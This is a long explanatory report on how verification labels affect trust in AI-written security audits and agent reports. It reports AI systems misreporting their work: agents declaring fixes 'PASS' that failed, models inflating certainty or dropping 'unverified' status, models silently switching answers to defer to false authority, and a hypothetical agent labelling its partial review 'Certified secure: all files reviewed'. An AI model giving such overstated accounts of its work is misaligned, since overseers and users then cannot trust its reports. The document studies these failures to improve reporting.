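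For one group of participants, a third of the labels were wrong: some real photographs had labels and some AI-generated images did not. These participants still relied on the labels. People were suspicious of the labels in general but had little success in telling which ones were wrong. In the group with wrong labels, 72% thought they had seen unlabeled AI-generated images, compared with 67% of the participants whose labels were all correct.

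Something similar could happen in an audit that marks 10 of its 40 findings "confirmed". If the auditor ran out of time to test the other 30, readers who assume the unlabeled findings are weaker may put off fixing serious flaws.

### Whether labels reduce checking

Few experiments have tested whether a label makes people check less. The most relevant is a 2026 study by Wischnewski and three colleagues, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but both effects weakened once participants had used the system.

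Users may therefore learn from experience to discount a misleading label, but only if they find out when the system is wrong. Readers of safety reports may rarely find out, so the label's initial effect could last much longer.

Labels can also change what people think of a system without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Warning people about this tendency reduced their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11. Even the larger effect is small. It means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than one who did not about 55% of the time. The warnings had limited effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.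 Similarly, a reader who reports distrusting an AI-written audit may still act on it.

A verification label made some students more willing to use AI-generated material, but they still questioned it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a British university. A teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions against the course materials, and students received them with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". In informal interviews and feedback, 36 students described how they had responded to the label.

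The students' trust depended on knowing who had done the checking. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," one said, meaning the graduate teaching assistant. Another took the label more seriously after recognizing the name of someone from tutorials. One student reported becoming more critical, because there was less need to ask whether the material was right and more time for deeper questions.

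The students may be sincere, but their accounts don't measure how much they checked. Nobody received the same material without the label, so the study can't show what effect the label had. Exam results for the half of the course with the new materials were 2.34 marks out of 50 better than the trend in the other half would predict. The difference could come from the extra practice questions, or from students moving their revision time to the half with more resources.

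Dang and Nguyen also warn that a label can remain after proper checking has stopped. Producing and checking each week's materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the university generated ten times as much material without giving the assistant more time, the checking could become superficial while the label and the name on it stayed the same. Students who had learned to trust the assistant would have no way to notice. Dang and Nguyen suggest recording who checked what and when.

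### The penalty for AI authorship

Many people trust a text less if they think an AI system wrote it. This could reduce over-trust in machine-generated reports, but only if readers become more skeptical of the false claims in particular.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 online comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false choice between two options. Everyone rated comments from the same collection, but different groups saw different statements about who had written them.

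| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| No statement | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Ratings of sound comments hardly varied with the stated author. But people who believed that a person was mainly responsible were much more lenient toward bad arguments, and they finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They may have read less carefully because they assumed a human author had thought the argument through.

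Comments attributed to AI did no worse than comments with no stated author, so these results show a benefit from the human label rather than the penalty for AI that is usually described. The label "human with AI assistance" had the same effect as "human". Participants took it to mean that a person had supplied the ideas and an AI system had polished them. A company that puts an employee's name on a report written mainly by AI, with a note about "AI assistance", might therefore get the full benefit of human authorship even if the employee contributed very little.

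Labeling a text as AI-generated can make false claims more convincing. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which Lin and Zhang used GPT-4 to write accurate and misleading posts about health. Some participants saw a red notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI". According to The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts and raised that of misleading ones among more than 400 participants. General distrust of AI would have lowered both, so it cannot explain this result. Nahar and colleagues found no similar increase for sound or fallacious comments attributed to AI, so the result may be specific to those posts or that notice.

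In other studies, the label made little difference. Gallegos and colleagues found that it did not stop political messages from persuading people, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. In the chatbot experiment, a notice that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect on trust. In Khojah and colleagues' study, software practitioners spent extra time on supposedly AI-generated code, which may be the most encouraging result for safety reports if it helped them find more errors.

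### How far the results apply to professional audits

None of these experiments gave security engineers or compliance officers a complete audit with and without a label. How well each result applies to these readers depends on what they know and what other information they have.

The increases that de Almeida and colleagues found seem most relevant to purchasing. An employee choosing among 30 suppliers may know little about each one beyond its certificates, much like participants who read a short description of a job-screening system. The label should matter less to an engineer who has the full report and the source code and can test a "confirmed" flaw, except perhaps in deciding which flaw to test first.

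The robo-adviser result is weak evidence about engineers because the participants were members of the public who probably knew little about formal verification. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might respond differently. An engineer who knows how strong a proof can be might trust a "verified" component much more.

Accountants and their clients are an intermediate case. They know the vocabulary better than the public does, but the accounting profession still worries about an expectation gap among users of its reports. Professional training may reduce misreadings of familiar labels such as "limited assurance", but it may not help with a new label that an AI system has applied to its own findings.

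The tendency to rely on a known checker probably carries over well to auditing, because companies often use the same auditor for years. This reliance may serve them well while the auditor's methods stay the same. If the audit firm then gives most of the work to an AI system, clients may still trust the partner's signature because of earlier audits that people carried out.

Nahar and colleagues' task is fairly close to judging the reasoning in an audit, and nothing suggests that professionals are unaffected by a human name. But the participants in that study had only the text of a short comment, while a professional can ask for the test results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results probably apply best to quick triage, when someone sorts dozens of findings by their labels before reading any closely.

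Professionals also work under rules that these experiments did not include. A company might require engineers to fix any flaw marked "confirmed" within seven days and allow 90 days for the rest. The engineers would then fix the marked flaws first even if they didn't believe the label.

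## AI systems that read assurances written by other systems

The first reader of a machine-generated report is often another AI system. A coding agent reads its subagents' reports before writing its own, and an auditor model may start from a scanner's results. Bitsight's *Instant Insights for SOC 2 Reporting* describes a feature that summarizes suppliers' SOC 2 reports for their customers, with page references to the original. The US Department of Energy describes AI models that generate safety analysis reports for nuclear reactor licensing, and a planned "reviewing agent" that will check AI-generated documents against the regulator's guidance before submission.

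When AI systems read each other's reports in a chain, a person may see only the last one. If an earlier model accepted a false claim, that person could read the last report carefully and still find no sign of the error.

### How a tentative finding gains certainty

Suppose a scanner reports that an upload page "may" let visitors overwrite files. A second model summarizes this as "lets visitors overwrite files", and a third lists it under confirmed vulnerabilities, although nobody has tested it. If the scanner's "may" findings are right 40% of the time, and readers expect a plain statement to be right 90% of the time, dropping "may" leads readers to overestimate the chance that the finding is right by 50 percentage points.

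In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth judged whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original. The sixth model's judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical human annotator's did. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it in radiology sentences.

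Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. In the radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently affected 20% of the remaining sentences, the total would have been 67%, so the later paraphrases had less effect than the first. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, so the models had more hedges to drop. Security findings with many hedges might also keep gaining certainty over repeated paraphrases.

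These figures probably overstate the problem for long reports. When the models rewrote or summarized whole documents, certainty changed for 15% to 25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. Summaries can also make a claim broader. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries by AI models as in summaries by people. The models it tested are all now outdated.

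Even an explicit warning can disappear when a model condenses text. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that summarizers dropped an "unverified" status in 10–13% of their outputs, and models that compress notes for later use dropped it in 36–90%. A downstream model could then treat the claim as settled. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how one agent can over-trust another's output even without careless wording. An agent that was unsure between two nearly equal options passes on only the one it chose, in the same form as if it had been certain. The next agent may take a correctly completed field or a fluent answer as a sign that someone checked the content. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a related problem with evaluation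 results. If one component's "pass" is reported without a statement of what the test covered, later components can treat it as true of the whole system.

Such a "pass" may also be wrong to begin with. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten code fixes that agents had reported as done in a working multi-agent system, and four failed. With only ten cases, the true failure rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

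### False assurances and false alarms about code

The next model in the chain could still catch a false claim by checking it. *Trusting the Tool* tested whether models do this when they audit code with an analysis tool. The test used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its developers' patched version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors ran 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

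In most of the audits, the model also received notes from the tool. These notes list the risky operations in the function, such as reading from an array, and state which checks protect each operation and which are missing. The experimenters altered some of the notes to include either a false assurance that a vulnerable function's missing check was present or a false alarm that a patched function's newly added check was missing. A model could refute either claim by reading the function.

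The experimenters compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. Any note draws attention to a particular place in the code, so comparing false notes with no notes could not have separated the effect of the falsehood from the effect of pointing the model to the right line.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes | Vulnerable functions: false assurance | Patched functions: true notes | Patched functions: false alarm |
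|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two they raised it, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

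Accuracy alone can hide a model's deference. With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of all functions vulnerable, so an assurance had little chance to change its verdicts. The experimenters therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

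asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. Across the seven further models, it averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). On average, false assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by 11 points, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6 points. The experimenters wrote down this hypothesis and the planned analysis before running the seven models, but no outside party recorded the date.

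The models' written answers suggest that they look for the check after reading an alarm but move on to the next operation after reading an assurance. deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. The difference does not seem to come mainly from ability. When the experimenters asked the same model, in a separate call, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

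In that separate test, deepseek-chat was also too ready to reject alarms. It rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings, compared with 2% of the tool's true assurances. Its resistance to false alarms may therefore come partly from a general distrust of alarms, which would be harmful when an alarm is correct.

The fall in detection could also come from either the false assurance or the loss of a warning. On a vulnerable function, the true notes warned that a check was missing, and the false notes replaced this warning with an assurance. Detection did not recover when the experimenters removed every assurance, true or false, from the notes, so losing the warning may explain much of the drop. In practice the two usually occur together, because a tool that wrongly reports a check also fails to warn that the check is missing.

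The asymmetry matters for safety labels because nearly all of them are assurances. "Certified", "complete" and "no issues found" suggest that the work is done, while a reported vulnerability is an alarm. An auditor model that reads a scanner's report may spend its effort disputing the findings and accept the parts reported as clean. Out of 100 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat would miss about 25 when given true notes and 36 when given false assurances. The extra misses occur where the scanner was already wrong, so the auditor's check is not independent of the scanner's and adds less than it appears to.

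The experimenters tested assurances that cited particular lines of code, not labels on whole reports. A model could have checked those lines, but a label such as "certified" gives it nothing specific to check. A model might accept such a label even more readily, or it might ignore the label because it has no bearing on any one line.

### An auditor that sees only reports

The models in that study could always see the code. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) examined an auditor that depends mostly on what other agents wrote. Six agents run a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. The experiment introduces a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicts earlier figures. Each agent reports whether it noticed a problem, what kind it was and which step it suspects as the origin, and adds a free-text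 explanation. A separate auditor model then tries to identify the step where the defect entered.

Arslan designed the study to test a registered hypothesis that agents would report fewer problems when told that responsibility was shared rather than individual, and that this gap would widen as more companies divided the chain among them. With 345,600 requests to each of two models, the estimated widening was 1.1 percentage points for one and −1.3 for the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. The result rules out a large effect in this setting but not one of a few points. The findings about the auditor come from further analyses of the same data, most of them exploratory, so confidence in them depends a good deal on the later replications.

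When the chain's agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor in 95% of cases named a step that some agent had suggested. When none of the suggestions was right, which was often, the auditor found the true origin from the reports only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five possible steps. When given the raw documents for the same cases, it found the origin 60.3% of the time.

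Raw documents differ from reports in many ways. To isolate one difference, Arslan deleted the suspected-origin field from the reports and left everything else unchanged. In the table, the agents' suggestions count as right if at least one of them named the true origin.

| Model running the chain | Agents' suggestions | Auditor's accuracy with the field | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
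| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the field helps when the suggestions are wrong and hurts when they are right. Arslan expresses the overall change in accuracy as:

Δ = P(wrong) · Δ(wrong) + P(correct) · Δ(correct)

For GPT-4.1 Mini, the suggestions were wrong in 59.5% of the cases that included them, so the net gain from deletion is 0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7, or about 19 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they were wrong in only 27%, which gives a gain of less than one point. Setting Δ to zero shows that, with these figures, deletion helps only if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. An operator can estimate this error rate by planting known defects and counting how often the agents identify the right step.

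*Trusting the Tool* reports a similar trade-off. When the notes were true, removing all assurances from them lowered detection by 10 points, so true assurances can be useful even though false ones mislead.

More capable auditors had the same weakness. On the GPT-4.1 Mini chains with wrong suggestions, deleting the field raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. When Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated software delivery process, deletion again raised accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, by 48 and 61 points, but this time it did not clearly lower it when they were right. The documents there seem to have contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the origin unaided. The harm from withholding a conclusion therefore depends on how good the remaining evidence is.

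The auditor also handled false alarms differently from the code auditors. Arslan ran it on cases without a defect and told it that there might be nothing to find. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases on GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 62.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 chains. The code auditors could look for a check that had been reported missing, while this auditor had only the reports and the initial documents. Models may reject false alarms mainly when they can check them.

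The auditor made no allegation in any of the 7,996 cases where all the agents stayed silent, which was correct because none of those cases had a defect. This result is consistent with an auditor that repeats what it reads, but it doesn't show how often the auditor would catch a defect that every agent had missed.

### Whether the source of a claim matters

Roy and colleagues tested in a small pilot whether models defer more to some sources than others. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. Each model then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, presented either as output from an analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer.

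| Model | Switched after the tool's finding | Switched after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The radiologist's supposed authority is only one possible explanation. The tool's finding arrived as structured data after the model asked for it, while the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, much like a statement from the user. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these differences. In 7 of its 15 cases, Sonnet 5 never called the tool, so it never saw the false finding. The experimenters planned to use 251 cases but ran only 20.

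Opus 5's resistance to the tool may not reflect good judgment either. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, which suggests that it avoided the tool's errors by largely ignoring the tool, and so gained little from its correct findings.

The models' explanations rarely revealed the switch. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm in an image as normally curved. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it said the same diaphragm had lost its normal curve. Someone who read only the second answer would take it for a confident reading of the image.

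### Separate checks and instructions

Telling a model to be skeptical did not reliably help. In *Trusting the Tool*, the most promising instruction presented each assurance as something "to verify". It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was not statistically significant. The experimenters had picked it as the best of four approaches using the same functions on which they measured the first gain, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

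They then moved the checking into a separate call. In the first call, the model compares each of the tool's claims with the code, quotes the deciding lines and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audits the function using the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's detection rose 6 points under false assurances and fell 5 points with true notes, but either change could be due to chance.

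In earlier trials, hiding the refuted claims helped only half as much as listing them, probably because a refuted assurance shows the auditor where a check is missing. The method doubles the number of calls, though the checking call is short.

Roy and colleagues also tried an instruction to verify the tool's findings against the image. The share of cases in which Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong answer fell from 83% to 50%, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

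A specific instruction worked much better in a simpler task. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, asked four models whether an edited passage kept the meaning of the original. Each edit changed one claim, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the rest of the passage was also reworded. A short checklist naming certainty, frequency, scope and similar features reduced wrong approvals of these reworded passages by 24 to 76 percentage points.

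The checklist probably helped because it told the models exactly what to compare in the two texts they were given. Without it, one model noticed that "often" had become "always" but called the change minor and approved the passage. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads models to reject accurate full paraphrases. The checklist did make one of the four models somewhat too strict, since that model accepted only 69 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

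### How far the comparison with people holds

*Trusting the Tool* and Roy and colleagues both borrow the term "automation bias" from research on people. The asymmetry in the code audits resembles the results for breast-screening readers, who did worse when their AI system missed a cancer but not when it raised a false alarm. The parallel with people is weaker for the effect of who gives the advice, because an earlier experiment that Roy and colleagues cite found that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

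People may skip checks because they are tired, short of time or sharing responsibility with others, but none of these reasons applies to a language model in any obvious way. A model may accept an assurance because its training rewarded agreeing with what users tell it, and the code experiments could not rule this out. Explanations based on fatigue or shared responsibility therefore shouldn't be extended to models without separate evidence.

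Remedies that work for people don't automatically work for models either. Asking people to decide before they see a machine's advice can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* tested this approach by having deepseek-chat audit the code alone, then reconsider with the notes. The model made better use of true notes but gained only 5 points under false assurances. Separate checking is easier to arrange with models because a new call has no memory of an earlier verdict, whereas a company would need a second reviewer if the first had already seen "certified".

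Errors also spread differently. Companies that use the same auditor model share its blind spots, whereas ten radiologists have different training and habits.

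## Wording a report so that trust matches the evidence

A person or AI system that sees only the word "confirmed" has to guess how much checking took place. Whoever produced the report usually knows and can state it beside the label.

### What belongs beside a label

Seven items let a reader judge how much trust a labeled claim deserves. The table lists each with a mistake readers can make when it is missing.

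| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Taking "the upload page rejects oversized files" to mean that the whole service is secure |
| The test performed | Treating a program that printed a success message as a working attack |
| Coverage | Reading silence about an unopened file as a clean result |
| Who or what checked the claim | Assuming that an outside firm did the checking when the agent checked its own work |
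| The checker's independence | Counting two runs of one model as two checks |
| The label's past precision | Giving "confirmed" a 95% chance of being right when half of such claims are |
| When the claim lapses | Relying on a result for code that has since changed |

Past precision is probably the hardest item to supply. It should come from similar claims about similar software and include the counts, such as "maintainers accepted 1 of 5", because "20%" alone doesn't show how little data there is. Even a label that was right in all its first ten uses could have a true precision as low as 69%. If a label has no track record yet, the report should state that.

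To judge a checker's independence, a reader needs to know whether the checker used the same model as the finder, saw the finder's conclusion before checking, or works for the company under review. For an outside audit of an AI company, an AI Assurance Level would summarize how much the auditor took on trust.

Writers don't have to repeat all seven items for every claim. A report with 40 findings can state the items that findings share once, and then give only the items that differ for each finding. If another AI system will read the report, the evidence should also make sense without the conclusion, since Arslan's auditors often did better when nobody had suggested an answer.

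### Rewriting "Certified secure"

Suppose a company's coding agent reviews its invoicing service and heads the report "Certified secure: all files reviewed, 3 confirmed exploits". The heading contradicts itself unless someone has already fixed the vulnerabilities. A hurried reader might stop after "Certified secure" and miss the exploits.

Suppose also that the evidence is as follows. Version 4.2 of the service has 240 files. According to the tool log, the agent read 168 in full, searched 50 for specific problems and never opened the other 22, which handle refunds. It wrote attack programs for three suspected flaws, and all three printed a success message. A separate checker, which the agent could not alter, then ran each program on a fresh copy of the service and on a copy with a trial fix. The first program retrieved a secret that the checker had hidden in another customer's invoice. The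 second placed a file outside the upload folder, but only with an optional "shared folders" setting turned on. Both attacks failed on the fixed copy. The third program did nothing except print its message on both copies.

An engineer who had read the agent's report repeated the first attack. The company's engineers had accepted 41 of the last 50 flaws that passed the two-copy check. In an earlier trial, the agent had found 14 of 20 planted defects in files it read in full.

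| Wording | What it would need behind it | What this evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified" | An independent body, a named scheme and a stated scope | A review by the company's own agent |
| "secure" | Stated requirements, and tests that would probably have exposed a failure to meet them | At least one serious flaw in normal use |
| "all files" | A log showing that the agent received the full text of every file | 168 of 240 files, or 70% |
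| "reviewed" | A measured detection rate | About 70% of planted defects, in the files it read |
| "3" | Three distinct flaws | Two flaws and one open question |
| "confirmed" | An effect that only the flaw explains, and a repetition by someone who did not find it | Both for one flaw, and the first for another |
| "exploits" | Attacks that work on a normal configuration | One attack |

An accurate summary could read:

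> A logged-in customer can read other customers' invoices, and this needs fixing now. An automated check reproduced this attack on version 4.2, and an engineer who had read the AI agent's report repeated it. An upload can also place files elsewhere on the server, which needs fixing if you use shared folders. The automated check reproduced this attack, but no person has repeated it. A possible flaw in password resets is still open because the test could not show whether it is real. Engineers accepted 41 of the last 50 flaws that passed the automated check. The company's own AI agent did this review, and no outside body has certified the service. The agent read 168 of 240 files in full, searched 50 for specific problems and did not open the 22 that handle refunds. In a trial it found 14 of 20 planted defects in files it read, so it has probably missed some flaws. These findings apply to version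 4.2 and lapse on March 1, 2027, or when the code they concern changes.

The summary is much longer than the heading, but its first sentence contains the most urgent fact. A reader should be about 82% sure of the upload flaw, and surer of the invoice flaw because the engineer reproduced it.

Readers can also use the coverage and detection figures to estimate how many flaws the agent missed. If flaws are spread evenly and the partial searches catch nothing, the agent finds 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of them. With two real findings, the estimate is about two missed flaws, though with such small numbers there could easily be none or several.

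### Curl's status labels

The company in this example judges its own findings. When outsiders report flaws to a software project, the maintainers may disagree with them, as curl's maintainers often have with AI-written reports. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker. *Scrutinize our assessments*, a post on Stenberg's blog, explains the status labels the maintainers use there.

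Every report of a claimed or suspected security problem first gets the label "vuln:ASSESS", whatever its author called it. Anyone can comment while the maintainers decide. The maintainers then change the label to "vuln:LOW" or "vuln:MEDIUM" if they accept the problem as a vulnerability, or to "vuln:NONE" if they consider it an ordinary bug. Anyone can object to the decision, and the maintainers will reassess if the argument is convincing.

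A report's author can still write "confirmed" in the text, but the status shows that the project has not yet agreed. Because the two are separate, anyone could also measure a scanner's precision by counting how many of its reports moved from "assess" to "low" or "medium", and publish the result beside its next batch.

That count would leave out the most serious flaws, because curl privately handles those rated high or critical. The maintainers also aren't neutral, since every vulnerability they accept creates work for them, and Stenberg openly aims to decline more reports of flaws that harm no real users. The right to object is therefore important to the design.

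### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A general disclaimer is the easiest way to discourage over-trust, but it may not change what people do. In the chatbot experiment from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the warning stayed above the conversation throughout but did not reliably make people less certain that they were in the right in the personal conflicts they had discussed. A small benefit remains possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the strongest warning includes a fall in certainty of 0.20 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

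Stating how uncertain each answer is should help more, because it shows readers which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. They saw an AI system's answers, half of them wrong, with uncertainty scores in one of three formats or with no scores. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

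| Uncertainty shown for | Participants agreed with the AI | Participants answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word, by highlighting | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No format significantly changed accuracy, but scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, perhaps because the checking seemed to have been done already.

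The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and such scores are often too low for wrong answers. They are also self-assessments, unlike a statement such as "engineers accepted 41 of the last 50", which is based on outcomes. A track record might help readers more, but this experiment didn't test one.

Phrasing may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

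### What highlighting implies about the rest

Highlighting uncertain words was the only format that significantly raised agreement with the AI. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for locating uncertain passages, suggests this might be because readers infer that someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers are also weakest when the model repeats the same mistake every time, so those mistakes may not be highlighted.

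Other systems highlight the facts that support an answer. *HoT* (2025) raises the concern that these highlights could persuade people to accept wrong answers, and tries having a second model rate each highlight. In wrong answers, 13.8% of the highlights got a low rating, more than twice the share in correct answers. But the other 86% of highlights in wrong answers got a medium or high rating, so a reader would often get no clear warning.

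When a security report highlights doubtful findings, readers may assume that the other findings were checked. The report should give those other findings an explicit status, such as "not tested".

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The FRC's suggestion that reviewers form their own view first has some experimental support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. The review also reports that three measures of this general kind did not reduce bias among 373 people making psychiatric risk decisions.

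Committing to an answer first also doesn't stop people from switching later. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography readers gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Based on the figures for all readers, the feedback would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 74% of cases.

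Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion may even be a disadvantage when the AI is better than the person. The randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate* gave clinicians an AI system's opinion either before or after they made their own assessment. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, those who saw it before scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so the clinicians had little to gain from making their own assessment first.

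Another approach is to make readers answer questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who had to imagine changing one of its steps missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate reviews, so the experiment is weak support for adding questions to a report.

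### Sources compared with explanations

Supporting information lets readers check a claim, but some kinds mainly persuade them to accept it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds in an experiment with 162 people. Each judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

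The published results give each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. From these we can calculate how many wrong answers the group accepted (x) and how many correct answers it rejected (y). For every 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, x + y is 100 minus the accuracy percentage, and x − y is the acceptance percentage minus 70.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Correct answers rejected, per 100 |
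|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 18 | 1 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different mistakes. People given the explanation caught about 12 of every 30 wrong answers, compared with 22 for those given the full article and 24 for those given the paragraphs. If every accepted answer were then labeled "verified by a human", 79% of the labeled answers would be correct in the explanation group, 89% in the article group and 91% in the paragraphs group.

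The explanation group reported much more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though it trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their sources. Readers may therefore not realize how much an explanation has influenced them.

The experiment was a hard test of explanations because Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model asked to look for errors might have helped more. The participants were members of the public, and professionals who care about the data might rely less on explanations.

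The result still suggests putting the relevant lines of code and the test output beside "confirmed", since they are more like the three paragraphs than a fluent account of why the finding is right, which is closer to the explanation. For summaries and lists, people did better with the full article than with the explanation, so a broad conclusion such as "access controls are adequate" probably needs a link to the full evidence.

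### Access to the work record

Readers who can search the record of the work behind a report can check claims that its author did not expect anyone to question. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present an AI research system that saves its queries, code and intermediate results in an organized record. They tested whether access to this record helps people find errors.

The experimenters inserted false statements into a research paper based on the system's work, then gave eight reviewers an hour to examine it. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the record and an AI "audit agent" that could search it and answer questions.

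| Measure | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but it comes from only four people per group and from the system's own developers. The experiment also can't separate the value of the record from the value of the AI help. The 19 unmatched findings in the second group may include false alarms and real errors that nobody had inserted.

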